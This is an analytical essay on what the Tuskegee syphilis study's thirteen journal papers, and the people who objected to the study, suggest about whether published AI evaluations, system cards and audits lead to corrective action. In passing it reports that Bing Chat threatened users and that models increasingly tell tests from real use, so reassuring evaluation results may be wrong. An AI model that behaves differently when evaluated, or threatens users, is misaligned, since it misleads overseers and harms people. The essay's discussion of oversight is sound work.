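# What the Tuskegee study's published papers suggest about whether disclosed AI evaluations lead to action

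## The Tuskegee study and the question it raises about AI evaluations

The US Public Health Service (PHS) ran the Tuskegee syphilis study in and around Macon County, Alabama, from 1932 to 1972. PHS doctors followed 399 Black men with syphilis and 201 without it to see what the disease does when untreated. Syphilis is a bacterial infection, passed on mainly through sex, that can lie dormant for decades and then damage the heart, blood vessels and brain. The men did not know they were in an experiment. *The Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*, from the CDC, which ran the study in its last years, records that researchers told them they were being treated for "bad blood", a local term that covered syphilis, anemia and fatigue.

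Much of what historians know about the study's methods comes from PHS letters in the National Archives. *Racism and Research* (Brandt, 1978) used them to show that the doctors first planned six months of observation and found that men came forward only when offered treatment. Most received a mercury ointment that had no effect. In 1933 the PHS decided to keep observing the men until they died, because it wanted autopsies. It kept them in the study with aspirin, hot meals and burial money, and it presented the spinal tap, a painful diagnostic test, as a "special treatment". When the Army drafted several of the men in 1941 and told them to start treatment, the PHS asked the draft board to exempt 256 men from treatment, and the board complied. Penicillin became the standard drug for syphilis in the 1940s, but the PHS did not offer it. By 1952 almost 30 percent of the men had obtained some elsewhere,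 mostly in inadequate doses. By the end of the study, at least 28 men and perhaps more than 100 had died directly of syphilis.

In a 1933 textbook that Brandt quotes, J. E. Moore, an expert consultant to the study, put the risk of progression, relapse or death in latent syphilis at 25 to 30 percent without treatment and about 5 percent with it. Defenders of the study later argued that the drugs of the 1930s were toxic and that penicillin would have come too late. The drugs were toxic, but by Moore's figures they still greatly reduced that risk.

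Doctors could read about all of this in medical journals. The Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Tuskegee Syphilis Study* counts thirteen reports published between 1936 and 1973, and their figures clearly showed that untreated syphilis was shortening the men's lives. When a newspaper story caused an outcry in 1972, PHS spokesmen pointed to these publications in the agency's defence. Jones (1992), in *Bad Blood*, reports one official's claim that more than a dozen articles had gone out to a combined readership of well over 100,000 physicians. That number comes from an agency under attack and presumably adds up the journals' circulations, so it is weak evidence of how many people read the articles. Still, even a small fraction of it would be a great many doctors, and the study went on for thirty-six years after the first paper.

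The men in the study did not read the papers. Charles Pollard, one of the subjects, told reporters that the doctors had kept talking about bad blood and "never mentioned syphilis to me, not even once."

AI researchers who mention Tuskegee tend to do so for a different reason. McKee (2023), a researcher at Google DeepMind, discusses the study in an appendix to *Human Participants in AI Research* on the history of research ethics. He draws lessons about informed consent, the well-being of participants and the exploitation of a disadvantaged community, and notes that the study ended after a leak to the press. The appendix does not mention the journal papers, although it quotes Brandt's article, which describes them. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) cites Tuskegee under the heading "Obtaining Consent". Two papers are too few to show what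 the whole field does, and the lesson about consent is sound. But that lesson concerns how research should begin, while the publication history bears on what happens after someone publishes evidence of harm, as AI developers and their critics now regularly do.

### AI evaluations and related documents

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves, and may be run by the model's developer or by outsiders. In 2025, for example, several companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This example comes from the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey written with guidance from more than 100 experts.

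Developers usually publish results of this kind in a system card, a document released with a model that reports its evaluations and safeguards. A system card may disclose that an outside group tested the model before release, but according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give little detail about their methods.

An AI audit assesses a named system, independently of its developers, to hold someone to account. In a well-known audit, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru used a diverse set of faces to test commercial products that classify a person's gender from a photograph, from companies including IBM, Microsoft and Face++. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) recounts that they exposed a hidden bias.

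An incident report describes a harm or near harm involving an AI system. After Microsoft launched its web assistant Bing Chat in February 2023, users publicly reported that it sometimes became aggressive and threatened them. These accounts were informal incident reports. Microsoft never published a report of its own, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) treats this omission as selective disclosure.

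A frontier safety framework sets out a developer's rules for testing its most capable models and responding to the results. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. These frameworks can contain if-then commitments, which require the developer to add a stated safeguard or restriction if a test shows a stated capability. For example, a developer might commit to withholding any model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen until the model has filters that block such requests.

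The parallel with Tuskegee is loose. A system card resembles the PHS papers in that it comes from the organisation whose conduct is in question, which is also the one best placed to change that conduct. But the PHS doctors wrote up the deaths as findings about a disease. People who evaluate AI models are often looking for danger, so their readers should be quicker to recognise a warning. The research itself also did the harm at Tuskegee, whereas an AI evaluation usually examines a product that may do harm somewhere else.

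### The steps from finding to correction

Disclosure leads to a correction only if someone publishes the finding, outsiders read it, and some of them understand that it describes a wrong, or at least a danger. Their concern then has to reach someone with the power to act, and that person has to act. If any of these steps fails, the harm can continue.

The PHS papers were published, but findings about AI systems may never be. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes completed but unreleased audits of child-welfare and employment systems in Latin America. It also reports finding no fully published independent audit of a deployed AI system in Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that when developers give outsiders access but can hold back adverse findings, they can reduce disclosure to a statement that a review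 took place. It gives METR's Frontier Risk Report as a better precedent. METR, which evaluates AI models, used nonpublic information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and did not need their approval to publish, although the published version leaves out some supporting context without marking each omission.

It is harder to observe whether anyone reads a published finding and what they make of it. Brandt writes that forty years of reports drew no significant protest from the medical community. According to the Encyclopedia of Alabama, physicians occasionally questioned the study's ethics at lectures or after a paper appeared, but PHS doctors dismissed their concerns. Both accounts can be true if the objections were few, but they differ on why publication did not lead to action. In Brandt's account, most readers did not recognize that the study was wrong, while in the encyclopedia's,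 some did but could not get anyone in authority to listen.

Brandt also points out that the government had no procedure for periodically reassessing the study's ethics or scientific value, so an appalled reader had no obvious place to complain except the PHS itself. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in military AI. It argues that model cards, short documents that describe a model, act as reputational signals with no connection to where decisions are made, and it proposes a formal power of veto. The paper illustrates this with a toy model that splits responsibility equally among a chain of actors and multiplies the chance of coordination by 0.95 for each additional actor. With six actors, the enforceable share of responsibility falls to 0.95⁵/6, or about 13 percent. A veto brings it back to 100 percent, but only because the paper sets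 it at that value, so the model explains the idea without giving evidence that vetoes work.

Even when the question reaches people who can act, they may decline to. In 1969 a committee at the CDC considered whether to end the Tuskegee study and decided to continue it.

Corrections can also happen without these steps. The companies that found a possible biological-weapons risk in 2025 added safeguards before release based on their own testing, without any outside reader having to act. This is weak evidence that *publishing* an evaluation leads to a correction. The prospect of publication may have made the companies more careful, but that effect would be very hard to detect from outside.

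### Grading the outcome

The outcomes below run from the weakest to the strongest, and only changes that reduce the harm, or orders from an authority, count as corrective action. A statement of concern does not count, because it can create an impression of accountability in the same way an audit can. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) repeats a warning from a 2024 review by Birhane and colleagues about powerful interests using audits for this purpose, which is called "audit-washing".

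| Outcome | Example | Corrective action? |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Jones reports that a PHS spokesman conceded in 1972 that he could see no reason, looking back, why the men could not have had treatment in the 1940s | No |
| Inquiry | The PHS's parent department appointed an advisory panel in August 1972 | No |
| Fix or added safeguard | AI companies released models in 2025 with extra protections against biological misuse | Yes |
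| Restriction | A developer limits who may use a model, or for what | Yes |
| Order or penalty from an authority | The UK Information Commissioner's Office fined TikTok for improper use of children's data | Yes, though a fine alone may leave the practice in place |
| Halt | The US government announced the end of the Tuskegee study in November 1972 | Yes |

Redress matters to people already harmed, but it does not fit on this scale because payment for past harm does not in itself reduce the harm still going on. The Tuskegee men and their families won a $10 million settlement in 1974, and *Can AI be Auditable?* credits external audits of a Dutch student-grant algorithm with leading to recourse for the people affected.

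An outcome's date matters as well as its grade. Halting the study in 1972 was the strongest possible response, but only 74 of the test subjects were still alive to benefit from it.

A lack of action is also not always a failure. By the 1950s there was no serious doubt that untreated syphilis was killing some of the men. AI evaluations are often much less conclusive, and Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. They add that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a reassuring result may be wrong too. If a developer reads a worrying evaluation and changes nothing, the strength of the evidence matters in judging whether the case is comparable to Tuskegee.

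### Why one famous case cannot give a rate

A more basic difficulty with reasoning from Tuskegee is that people remember it because publication did not lead to correction. If a few readers of the 1936 paper had protested and the PHS had stopped the study in 1937, hardly anyone would now have heard of it. People tend to forget cases in which disclosure quickly led to correction, so nearly all the notorious cases are failures, whatever the true proportion of failures.

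The Tuskegee case is weak evidence of how often published findings of harm go unheeded. As a rough illustration, suppose researchers publish 1,000 findings of serious harm in progress, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of going unheeded until it becomes a scandal. The chance of at least one scandal is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 percent. If the chance of going unheeded were 90 percent, a scandal would also be all but certain. So one case like Tuskegee barely helps us tell whether publication nearly always works or nearly always fails.

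This single case is enough to refute the idea that evidence of harm will always lead to action if it is published to a large expert readership. Because the letters and minutes survive, researchers can also see in unusual detail how the process broke down.

The public record on AI has selection problems too, and they bias it in different directions. *Can AI be Auditable?* notes that most AI audits are internal, so the public never hears of many of them. Some audits may be public because the organisation had already agreed to fix the problem, which would make disclosure look more effective than it is. Scandals attract more attention than quiet repairs, which makes disclosure look less effective. *Can AI be Accountable?* reports that the audits in Birhane and colleagues' review often led to significant sanctions and changes, but an audit that ended in a fine is much easier to find than one that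 nobody acted on.

Estimating how often disclosure leads to action requires a setting where someone has recorded the disclosures that changed nothing as well as those that worked. Rules that make every restaurant, hospital or factory of some type publish its results come closest to this, though they deal with simpler facts than the behaviour of an AI model. Audits, incident reports and developers' conduct under their own frameworks are more relevant to AI evaluations, but the records are patchier. Archives and detailed accounts of single incidents are almost no help in estimating rates, but they are the best evidence of who knew what, and of when someone with the power to act first heard about it.

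## What the Tuskegee papers told their readers, 1936 to 1973

The count of thirteen papers comes from a CDC compilation of papers numbered I to XIII. The compilation is listed in the National Library of Medicine's *Documents on the origin and development of the Tuskegee syphilis study* (2004), a catalogue of the documents that a government advisory panel gathered in 1972 and 1973. Some accounts give fifteen, possibly because they include two other papers from 1946, one on treated syphilis and one on trends in syphilis deaths, which the panel filed under the same numeral as the second Tuskegee paper. The panel's numerals also run to XV, but XIV is the compilation and XV is a background paper that the CDC wrote in 1972.

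The catalogue dates the thirteenth paper to 1971, but it was published in 1973, after the study had ended, so the panel probably had a manuscript. In the table, "controls" are the men without syphilis whom the PHS followed for comparison.

| Paper | Journal | Main finding | On the lack of treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, 1936 | Venereal Disease Information | 16% of syphilitic men free of signs of illness, against 61% of controls | Men "had never received treatment" |
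| II, 1946 | Journal of Venereal Disease Information | Nearly twice the proportion dead; life expectancy down about 20% | Loss stated for a man who "receives no treatment" |
| III, 1946 | Journal of Venereal Disease Information | More heart disease and other illness | Disease "uninfluenced by treatment" |
| IV, 1950 | American Journal of Syphilis, Gonorrhea and Venereal Diseases | More death and illness over 16 years, after adjustment for age | "Untreated" in the title |
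| V, 1953 | Public Health Reports | 145 autopsies, one refusal | Free tonics and painkillers; burial money in return for an autopsy |
| VI, 1954 | Public Health Reports and Milbank Memorial Fund Quarterly | Life expectancy down about 17% | Treatment too slight to alter the disease |
| VII, 1954 | Public Health Reports | Living conditions almost the same in both groups | Medical care too limited to "defeat the project" |
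| VIII, 1955 | Journal of Chronic Diseases | About 30% of autopsied syphilitic men dead of syphilitic lesions | "Untreated" in the title |
| IX, 1955 | Journal of Chronic Diseases | Almost 30% had received some penicillin, 7.5% an adequate dose | Low use put down to the men's "stoicism" |
| X, 1956 | Journal of Chronic Diseases | Late complications likely to contribute to more deaths | "Untreated" in the title |
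| XI, 1956 | Archives of Dermatology | 22 years of blood tests | "Untreated" in the title |
| XII, 1964 | Archives of Internal Medicine | Review of the study in its 30th year | "Untreated" in the title |
| XIII, 1973 | Journal of Chronic Diseases | Leaking heart valves in the older men | "Previous syphilis" in the 1971 title |

### What the figures showed

*Untreated syphilis in male Negro* (Vonderlehr, Clark and colleagues, 1936) compared the untreated men with the controls and with about 275 men who had received treatment in the first two years of infection. The main result, as Brandt gives it, was that only 16 percent of the untreated men showed no sign of illness, against 61 percent of the controls. That is about 64 of the 399 untreated men and 123 of the 201 controls. The PHS had chosen men in the latent stage of syphilis, when a patient often feels well, so some of them were probably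 ill without knowing it.

The comparison with treated men matters more for judging what readers could have concluded, because it gave them evidence in the very first Tuskegee paper that treatment would have helped. Vonderlehr and colleagues found that disease of the heart, blood vessels and nervous system was two to three times as common in the untreated men as in a comparable group who had received "even an inadequate treatment". Solomon (2000) quotes this finding in *The Rhetoric of Dehumanization*, an analysis of the papers' language. Treatment was not randomly assigned, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap, but the result agrees with what the textbooks of the time taught.

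The next papers reported on deaths as well as illness. Heller and Bruyere (1946), in *Untreated syphilis in the male Negro; mortality during 12 years of observation*, reported that the proportion of men who had died was nearly twice as high among the syphilitic men as among the controls. They called this fact "a very striking one" and estimated that untreated syphilis cut a younger man's life expectancy by about 20 percent. Later that year Austin Deibert and Martha Bruyere reported appreciably more illness among the syphilitic men. In 1950 Pasquale Pesare and two colleagues adjusted for age differences between the groups and still found significantly more death and illness among the men with syphilis.

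*Untreated Syphilis in the Male Negro*, the 1954 life-expectancy paper by Shafer, Usilton and Gleeson, has enough detail for any reader to compare deaths in the two groups. By the end of 1952, 165 of the 408 syphilitic men had died (40.4 percent), compared with 51 of the 192 controls (26.6 percent). At the controls' death rate, about 108 of the syphilitic men would have died, so there were roughly 57 extra deaths. Chance alone would produce a gap this wide about once in a thousand times.

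That sum ignores age, and a slightly older group would naturally lose more men. Shafer and colleagues also printed the deaths and years of observation for each five-year age band from 25 to 74, which allows a fairer comparison. Among the controls aged 50 to 54, 6.9 men died for every 1,000 years of observation. The doctors observed syphilitic men in this age band for a total of 838 years, so about six would have been expected to die at the controls' rate, but 23 did. Adding up the same calculation for all ten age bands gives 70 expected deaths, compared with 142 actual ones.

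By this estimate, untreated syphilis had doubled the men's death rate and killed about 72 of the 408 before the age of 75. The estimate is rough because only 38 controls had died in those age bands. The true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 90, and even 40 is a large number of deaths in a group that size.

Shafer and colleagues presented the result as a life table instead, which applies a group's death rates year by year to an imaginary 100,000 men aged 25. Of these men, 60,643 would reach age 70 at the controls' death rates, compared with 36,578 at the syphilitic men's rates. The average 25-year-old could expect 41.6 more years of life before 75 without syphilis and 34.7 with it, a loss of almost seven years. For men between 25 and 50, the loss was about 17 percent, slightly below the 1946 figure of 20 percent.

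The article also reported that the national death rate from syphilis had fallen by about 47 percent between 1939 and 1948, after a national control programme began in 1938. Its readers could therefore learn both that syphilis deaths were falling across the country and that men the PHS was observing were dying of the disease.

The syphilitic men might simply have been poorer than the men without syphilis, and poverty might have been killing them. Olansky, Simpson and Schuman tested this in *Environmental Factors in the Tuskegee Study of Untreated Syphilis*, published in the same issue of Public Health Reports. Interviewers questioned 133 men with syphilis and 87 without it about their families, schooling, work and property. The two groups were very similar. More than 80 percent of each were farmers, the median working week was 40 hours in both, and about a third of the active farmers in each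 owned their land. Olansky and colleagues concluded that the outstanding difference between the groups was that one had syphilis.

This check is weaker than it looks, because the researchers could interview only survivors. If the poorest syphilitic men had already died, the remaining ones would resemble the controls more than the original group did. The researchers were still satisfied with the check and told their readers that syphilis explained the deaths.

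A 1955 paper reported the autopsy results. According to Brandt, slightly more than 30 percent of the autopsied men with syphilis had died directly of syphilitic damage to the heart and blood vessels or the nervous system. Brandt's range of 28 to more than 100 deaths from syphilis is based on this paper. If 28 deaths were 30.4 percent of the total, the paper's exact figure, then doctors had autopsied about 92 men with syphilis. Applying the same percentage to all the men with syphilis gives more than 120 deaths.

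The higher figure is less certain, because the autopsied men may not have been typical and many of the others were still alive. But the percentage fits the earlier numbers. If syphilis killed 30.4 percent of the 165 men who had died by 1952, it killed about 50, fairly close to the 57 extra deaths in the simple comparison with the controls.

In a paper published in August 1956, Sidney Olansky and four colleagues wrote that "an appreciable number" of the surviving men had late complications, which would probably contribute to the deaths of some of them. Earlier papers had mostly counted men who were beyond help, but these men were alive, and PHS doctors knew where to find them. Penicillin might not have done much for damage so advanced, but the forecast gave readers a reason to ask whether it could.

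Donald Rockwell, Anne Yobs and Brittain Moore published *The Tuskegee Study of Untreated Syphilis: The 30th Year of Observation* in 1964. By then penicillin had been the standard treatment for well over a decade. Readers could learn from the title alone that doctors were still watching the disease run its course. Irwin Schatz, a physician, wrote a letter of protest in response to the report.

### Penicillin and the "defeat" of the study

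The spread of penicillin was a scientific problem for the PHS, because a study of untreated syphilis needs untreated patients. Olansky and colleagues reported in 1954 that 34 of the 133 syphilitic men they interviewed had received injections or medicine that might have been penicillin, and that 11 of the 34 had received more than five injections. They judged that medical care had not spread widely enough "to defeat the project".

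In November 1955, Stanley Schuman and four colleagues also asked whether treatment had "defeated" the study, and they also decided that it had not. The figure of almost 30 percent with some penicillin by 1952 comes from their paper, which put the share with an adequate dose at only 7.5 percent. The 1954 figure works out at 26 percent, but the two papers may have counted slightly different sets of men. More than nine in ten men had gone without proper treatment, and Schuman and his colleagues counted this as a success for the research.

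The papers also had to explain why so few men had obtained a drug that was by then in general use. They attributed this to the men's "stoicism", suspicion of hospitals and preference for herbs and tonics. Brandt objects that the men saw no need to go elsewhere because they believed government doctors were already looking after them.

The PHS's own publications support Brandt here. In *Twenty Years of Followup Experience in a Long-Range Medical Study*, a 1953 account of how the PHS kept in touch with the men, Rivers, Schuman and colleagues described patients who looked forward to the government doctor's visit and knew they could get pills and "spring tonic" from the nurse between visits. Some asked her for help, saying they were "Government patients". Olansky and colleagues gave two further reasons in 1954, that hospital care cost too much and that some men did not know it was available. A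 reader of all three papers would have had good grounds to doubt the stoicism explanation.

### What the papers left out

The researchers were quite open about some of their methods. Eunice Rivers, the nurse who followed the men for the whole study, explained with her co-authors that the PHS offered burial money only if the family allowed an autopsy. They also mentioned the free hot meals, the rides to the hospital and the tonics, and advised other investigators that the meals "meant more to the men than $50 worth of free medical examination". They wrote that when a man asked for financial help and was told there was none, he might point out that he needed it while he was living, not after he was dead. Rivers would then appeal to him to think of what the burial money would mean to his family.

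None of this told readers that the men thought they were receiving treatment. Brandt quotes letters that encouraged this belief. Before the spinal taps of 1933, the Macon County Health Department wrote to the men that it hoped they had had "a great deal of treatment for bad blood". The letter ended with a reminder, in capitals, that this was their last chance for "special free treatment". A 1938 letter told them that a doctor was coming to find out whether the treatment had improved their health.

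Rivers and colleagues described the same events very differently. They wrote that people "responded willingly" to the first blood tests and that the men received "excellent care". They referred to the spinal tap only as the "back shot", which they said some men "unjustifiably" blamed for later aches and pains.

The papers from 1953 and 1954 also omit the steps the PHS took to prevent treatment. Vonderlehr met local Black doctors in 1934 and asked them not to treat the men. The PHS gave county physicians lists of the subjects, with letters asking them to send any of these men back to the PHS. Olansky and colleagues counted only ten doctors in private practice in Macon County in 1932, so a few letters could have reached almost all of them. In the early 1940s the PHS warned the Alabama health department not to treat the men when its mobile clinic came to Tuskegee, much as it did with the draft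 board. Yet when Olansky and colleagues discussed why the men's medical care had hardly improved in twenty years, they wrote about cost, home remedies and "old superstitions".

But their paper also reports that 1,466 people tested positive for syphilis in the 1930 survey of the county, and that health workers treated 1,400 of them. Large numbers of poor Black residents had therefore accepted treatment two years before the study began. Brandt argues that the study rested on the assumption that such men would never receive treatment anyway, but the PHS had itself published this evidence against that assumption, as background.

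Some statements in the papers were misleading even as science. Vonderlehr and colleagues wrote in 1936 that the syphilitic men had never received treatment. But Vonderlehr had handed out the mercury ointment and had apparently given some of the younger men small doses of neoarsphenamine, an arsenic drug that was then a standard treatment. The doses were too small to cure anyone, so "untreated" was defensible as shorthand, but the claim of no treatment was false. Shafer and colleagues wrote that the PHS had been able to follow "the original experimental design", but according to Brandt, there seems to have been no written protocol, and the original plan was for a six-month study.

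The control group is another example. The study had 399 men with syphilis and 201 without in 1936, and 408 and 192 by 1954, a net shift of nine men into the syphilitic group. Brandt, citing the 1946 paper by Deibert and Bruyere, explains that when a control caught syphilis, the PHS moved him into that group. Such a man had a new infection, the stage at which syphilis is most contagious and a doctor has most reason to treat it. Shafer and colleagues nevertheless described all 600 men as having kept their original status, while Olansky and colleagues, in the same issue of Public Health Reports, printed both sets of figures without comment. A year earlier, Rivers and colleagues had assured readers that acute cases went for standard therapy when the PHS selected the men, but did not mention what happened to men infected later.

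In 1950 O. C. Wenger, a co-author of the first paper, wrote that "we have contributed to their ailments and shortened their lives". Brandt found this sentence in an unpublished typescript in the CDC's files. A doctor could learn from the figures in the journals that untreated syphilis was making the men ill and killing them, but not that the PHS was working to keep them untreated.

The papers' omissions left an ordinary subscriber little chance of discovering that the men had been deceived, since even the government panel that investigated the scandal appears to have missed it. The panel had the thirteen papers and a large collection of CDC correspondence, but it had not consulted the letters in the National Archives. Its 1973 report contained the sentence "Submitting voluntarily is not informed consent", from which Brandt infers that the panel believed the men had volunteered for an experiment.

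But a subscriber could see that something was wrong without the archives. The papers reported that PHS doctors examined these men repeatedly over many years, that a PHS nurse knew them personally, and that the disease was shortening their lives. That was enough for a reader to ask why nobody treated them. Because of the omissions, though, innocent explanations remained plausible, chiefly poverty, isolation and the men's own reluctance.

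### How far the papers travelled

Vonderlehr and colleagues presented the study's first results in May 1936 to the dermatology and syphilology section of the American Medical Association's annual meeting in Kansas City, and their paper appeared in print in September. The specialists at the meeting were probably among the people in the country best able to judge what leaving syphilis untreated meant.

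The PHS itself published six of the thirteen papers, in Venereal Disease Information, its successor and Public Health Reports. The Milbank Memorial Fund, which was paying for the burials and autopsies, reprinted the life-expectancy paper in its quarterly. The other seven papers went to journals outside the PHS, and from 1955 some of these were general journals with readers well beyond venereal disease specialists. Rivers and colleagues wrote theirs expressly for people planning long studies in other fields.

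Shafer and colleagues also announced a monograph combining the series, with a free copy for anyone who asked. The National Library of Medicine's catalogue lists the CDC's compilation but no finished monograph among the CDC papers, so the plan may have been dropped. The catalogue also shows that at least one researcher outside the series, Rosahn, discussed the study in a published work on the end results of untreated syphilis.

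The figure of 100,000 readers has much weaker support. Solomon traces it to Donald Printz, a doctor whom Charles Seabrook quoted in the Atlanta Journal in July 1972, within days of the first news story. Seabrook's article had the headline "Study Genocidal-CDC Doctor". If Printz was that doctor, the number came from a critic of the study inside the CDC. Solomon gives no method for the estimate, and it looks like a remark to a reporter rather than a calculation.

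A total of 100,000 readers across thirteen papers averages about 7,700 per paper, and a doctor who subscribed to the Journal of Chronic Diseases throughout could be counted four times. A much smaller group almost certainly took in the findings: the specialists who heard the paper in Kansas City, and the editors of the outside journals who accepted the later papers.

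## Who objected, and what ended the study

Historians know of only a few people who objected to the Tuskegee study before 1972. Most of the evidence is in government files that the National Library of Medicine put online in October 2023. The files include some of the protest letters and officials' correspondence about the protests, so readers can often see how far up the agency a complaint went.

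### Letters from outside doctors

The earliest well-documented objection came in 1955, nineteen years after the first paper. Count Gibson, a physician at the Medical College of Virginia, heard a PHS official say that the men did not know doctors were withholding treatment, the most damaging fact that the journals had left out. He wrote a letter of protest, which The Conversation calls the first confirmed criticism from outside the PHS. The reply reportedly did not satisfy him, but colleagues warned him that challenging such powerful men could damage his career, and he let the matter drop.

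Irwin Schatz, a cardiologist at Henry Ford Hospital in Detroit who was four years out of medical school, knew of the study only from the journals. He read its thirty-year report in the December 1964 issue of the Archives of Internal Medicine, and told Civil Beat, a Hawaii news site, that he reread it several times to make sure he had not misunderstood. He then sent three sentences to the lead author, Donald Rockwell. He wrote that he was "utterly astounded" that physicians would leave a potentially fatal disease untreated when they had an effective therapy. He assumed the researchers thought their information was worth the patients' "sacrifice", and suggested that, if so, the PHS and its doctors should re-examine their moral judgments.

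The National Library of Medicine's catalogue dates the letter to 11 June 1965. Some accounts give 1963 or 1964, but the article he was protesting had not yet been published in 1963.

Schatz never got a reply to his letter, which went to Rockwell's co-author Anne Yobs at the CDC. She told her superiors that it was "the first letter of this type we have received" and that she did not plan to answer it, according to *Irwin Schatz, 83, Rare Critic of Tuskegee Study, Is Dead*, a New York Times obituary reprinted by Portside.

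Yobs was wrong that nobody had complained before, since Gibson had written ten years earlier. Perhaps she meant letters about the 1964 paper, or perhaps nobody had kept Gibson's letter where she would see it. Either way, two doctors had independently reached the same conclusion, and each looked to the PHS like an isolated case. Her note also means that her superiors knew in 1965, seven years before the study ended, that an outside physician considered it immoral.

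Schatz told Civil Beat that he wrote to the lead author "not knowing what else to do". He later told Susan Reverby, a historian of the study, that he wished he had followed through. Reverby doubts that persistence would have helped, because the researchers did not think they were doing anything wrong. She seems right about the researchers, but if Schatz had persisted, he might have found someone other than a researcher to write to.

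His letter became public in 1972, when The Wall Street Journal obtained it through a Freedom of Information Act request. The library's catalogue lists it beside a letter from a Dr. Claude Friedman that also criticised the study. The catalogue dates Friedman's letter to 1972, but this could be the date of the memo that enclosed it, so it is unclear whether Friedman wrote before or after the study became a national scandal.

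### Complaints from inside the PHS

Peter Buxtun joined the PHS in San Francisco in 1965, where his job was to find people who might have syphilis and persuade them to get tested and treated. He learned about Tuskegee by overhearing a colleague in the coffee room. A doctor in Alabama had given penicillin to a man whom late syphilis had driven insane, and PHS officials were upset because the man was one of their subjects. Buxtun called the CDC to ask what it had on the study, and it sent him about ten reports.

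*Tuskegee Truth Teller*, in The American Scholar, describes what Buxtun did next, drawing partly on interviews with him about fifty years later. He read about the Nuremberg trial of Nazi doctors and wrote a report comparing their experiments with the PHS study. His supervisor expected the agency to fire Buxtun and asked him to forget the supervisor's name when it did. In November 1966 Buxtun wrote to William Brown, the head of the PHS's venereal disease section, asking whether anyone had told the men what the study was for. Brown drafted a reply that called them volunteers, "completely free to leave the study at any time", but apparently never sent it. Four months later he summoned Buxtun to Atlanta.

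In Buxtun's account of that meeting, John Cutler, a senior PHS doctor who had worked on the study, berated him and insisted that the sharecroppers were volunteers. Buxtun then read aloud, from what he took to be one of Cutler's reports, that the men would not have cooperated without the "suasion" of burial money. Cutler protested that he had not written it. He may well have been right, because Brandt quotes a sentence with the same unusual word from the November 1955 paper by Schuman and four colleagues, who did not include Cutler. If this was the passage Buxtun read, the PHS had published it in a medical journal eleven years before the meeting.

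Buxtun is the only witness to much of this, and his account reflects well on him. His letters and Brown's unsent draft are firmer evidence, and they show that a complaint had reached the official in charge of the study by the end of 1966, more than five and a half years before the newspaper story.

Buxtun left the PHS in 1968 to study law. That November he wrote to Brown again, this time stressing the politics. He pointed out that every man in the study was Black, which he called "political dynamite". Brown did not answer, but within three months the CDC convened a committee to review the study. The timing suggests that the letter prompted the review. If it did, this was the first objection to produce more than silence or a reprimand.

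Bill Jenkins, one of the first African Americans to work for the CDC, also objected from inside the PHS. He started there as a statistician in the 1960s and learned of the study within a year, according to a former student's recollection in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Many Tuskegees occur daily in the U.S* (2022). A UNC course page adds that he tried to bring the study to public attention before it ended. There is little doubt that he protested, but these retrospective accounts do not establish when he did so or how his superiors responded.

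### The reviews of 1965, 1969 and 1970

The CDC discussed the study on 5 April 1965, sixty-seven days before the date on Schatz's letter. Brandt quotes the minutes: "Racial issue was mentioned briefly. Will not affect the study." Officials also agreed to tell anyone who asked that treatment could no longer help these men, and that the men were getting better medical care than they would otherwise have had. The PHS therefore had an answer ready when Schatz wrote, but Yobs did not send it to him.

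The committee that followed Buxtun's second letter met on 6 February 1969, from 1:00 to 4:10 in the afternoon. The Tuskegee Syphilis Study Ad Hoc Advisory Panel's *Report on Charge I* (1973), part of the government's later inquiry, names seventeen people in the room, of whom eleven worked for the CDC and only five were committee members:

- Gene Stollerman, chairman of medicine at the University of Tennessee
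- Johannes Ipsen, a professor of community medicine at the University of Pennsylvania
- Ira Myers, Alabama's state health officer
- J. Lawton Smith, an ophthalmologist at the University of Miami
- Clyde Kaiser, of the Milbank Memorial Fund

Kaiser's employer had been paying for the burials and autopsies since 1935, and Myers ran a health department that had helped keep the men untreated in the 1940s. As The Conversation notes, Alabama passed a law in 1927 requiring medical personnel to report and treat every case of syphilis. The meeting's summary does not mention this law. The experts advising the committee included Sidney Olansky, who co-wrote six of the study's papers. Nobody present represented the men, and no lawyer attended.

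According to the summary, doctors had attributed only seven deaths primarily to syphilis. The 1955 autopsy paper, which Olansky co-wrote, implied at least 28. The lower figure may have come from a 1969 CDC count of just 276 of the men, but a committee weighing the study's harm needed the higher one.

The members also heard that treatment might set off a Herxheimer reaction, a flare-up that can follow the first dose of an effective drug, and that this could kill a man whose heart or nervous system was already damaged. The risk was a reason to treat such men carefully, or to explain the choice and let them decide. The committee advised treating only men with signs of active disease and continuing the study. Smith told the others they would never have another study like it and should "take advantage of it".

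One committee member, whom Katz does not name, disagreed. Katz's *Reservations About the Panel Report on Charge I* draws on a longer transcript and reports that he repeatedly argued that doctors had a moral obligation to treat the patients. The rest of the committee was partly worried about bad publicity, and was reassured by the idea that "good liaison with the local medical society" would spare the PHS from answering critics. One of the committee's recommendations was to build good relations with the doctors of Macon County.

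In 1970 three officials wrote memos about the study's future, and two of them, Arnold Schroeter and Yobs, recommended an orderly end. The Conversation quotes Yobs's explanation that the program had become more sensitive to "(potential) criticism". She still did not share Schatz's view, and it seems the prospect of exposure persuaded her when the moral argument had not.

James Lucas, the assistant chief of the venereal disease branch, wrote the third memo on 10 September 1970. He conceded that any further results would matter mainly to historians. "Nothing learned will prevent, find, or cure a single case of infectious syphilis", he wrote, nor would the results help the branch control venereal disease. But he advised continuing the study "along its present lines". The advisory panel's 1973 report prints his concession directly after the other two officials' advice to stop, and leaves out his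 conclusion. Someone who read only the report would assume that Lucas also wanted to end the study.

By the autumn of 1970, the officials in charge had heard that the study was immoral, politically dangerous and scientifically almost useless. The last criticism came from their own assistant chief, but they continued the study for another twenty-two months.

### Objections that left little trace

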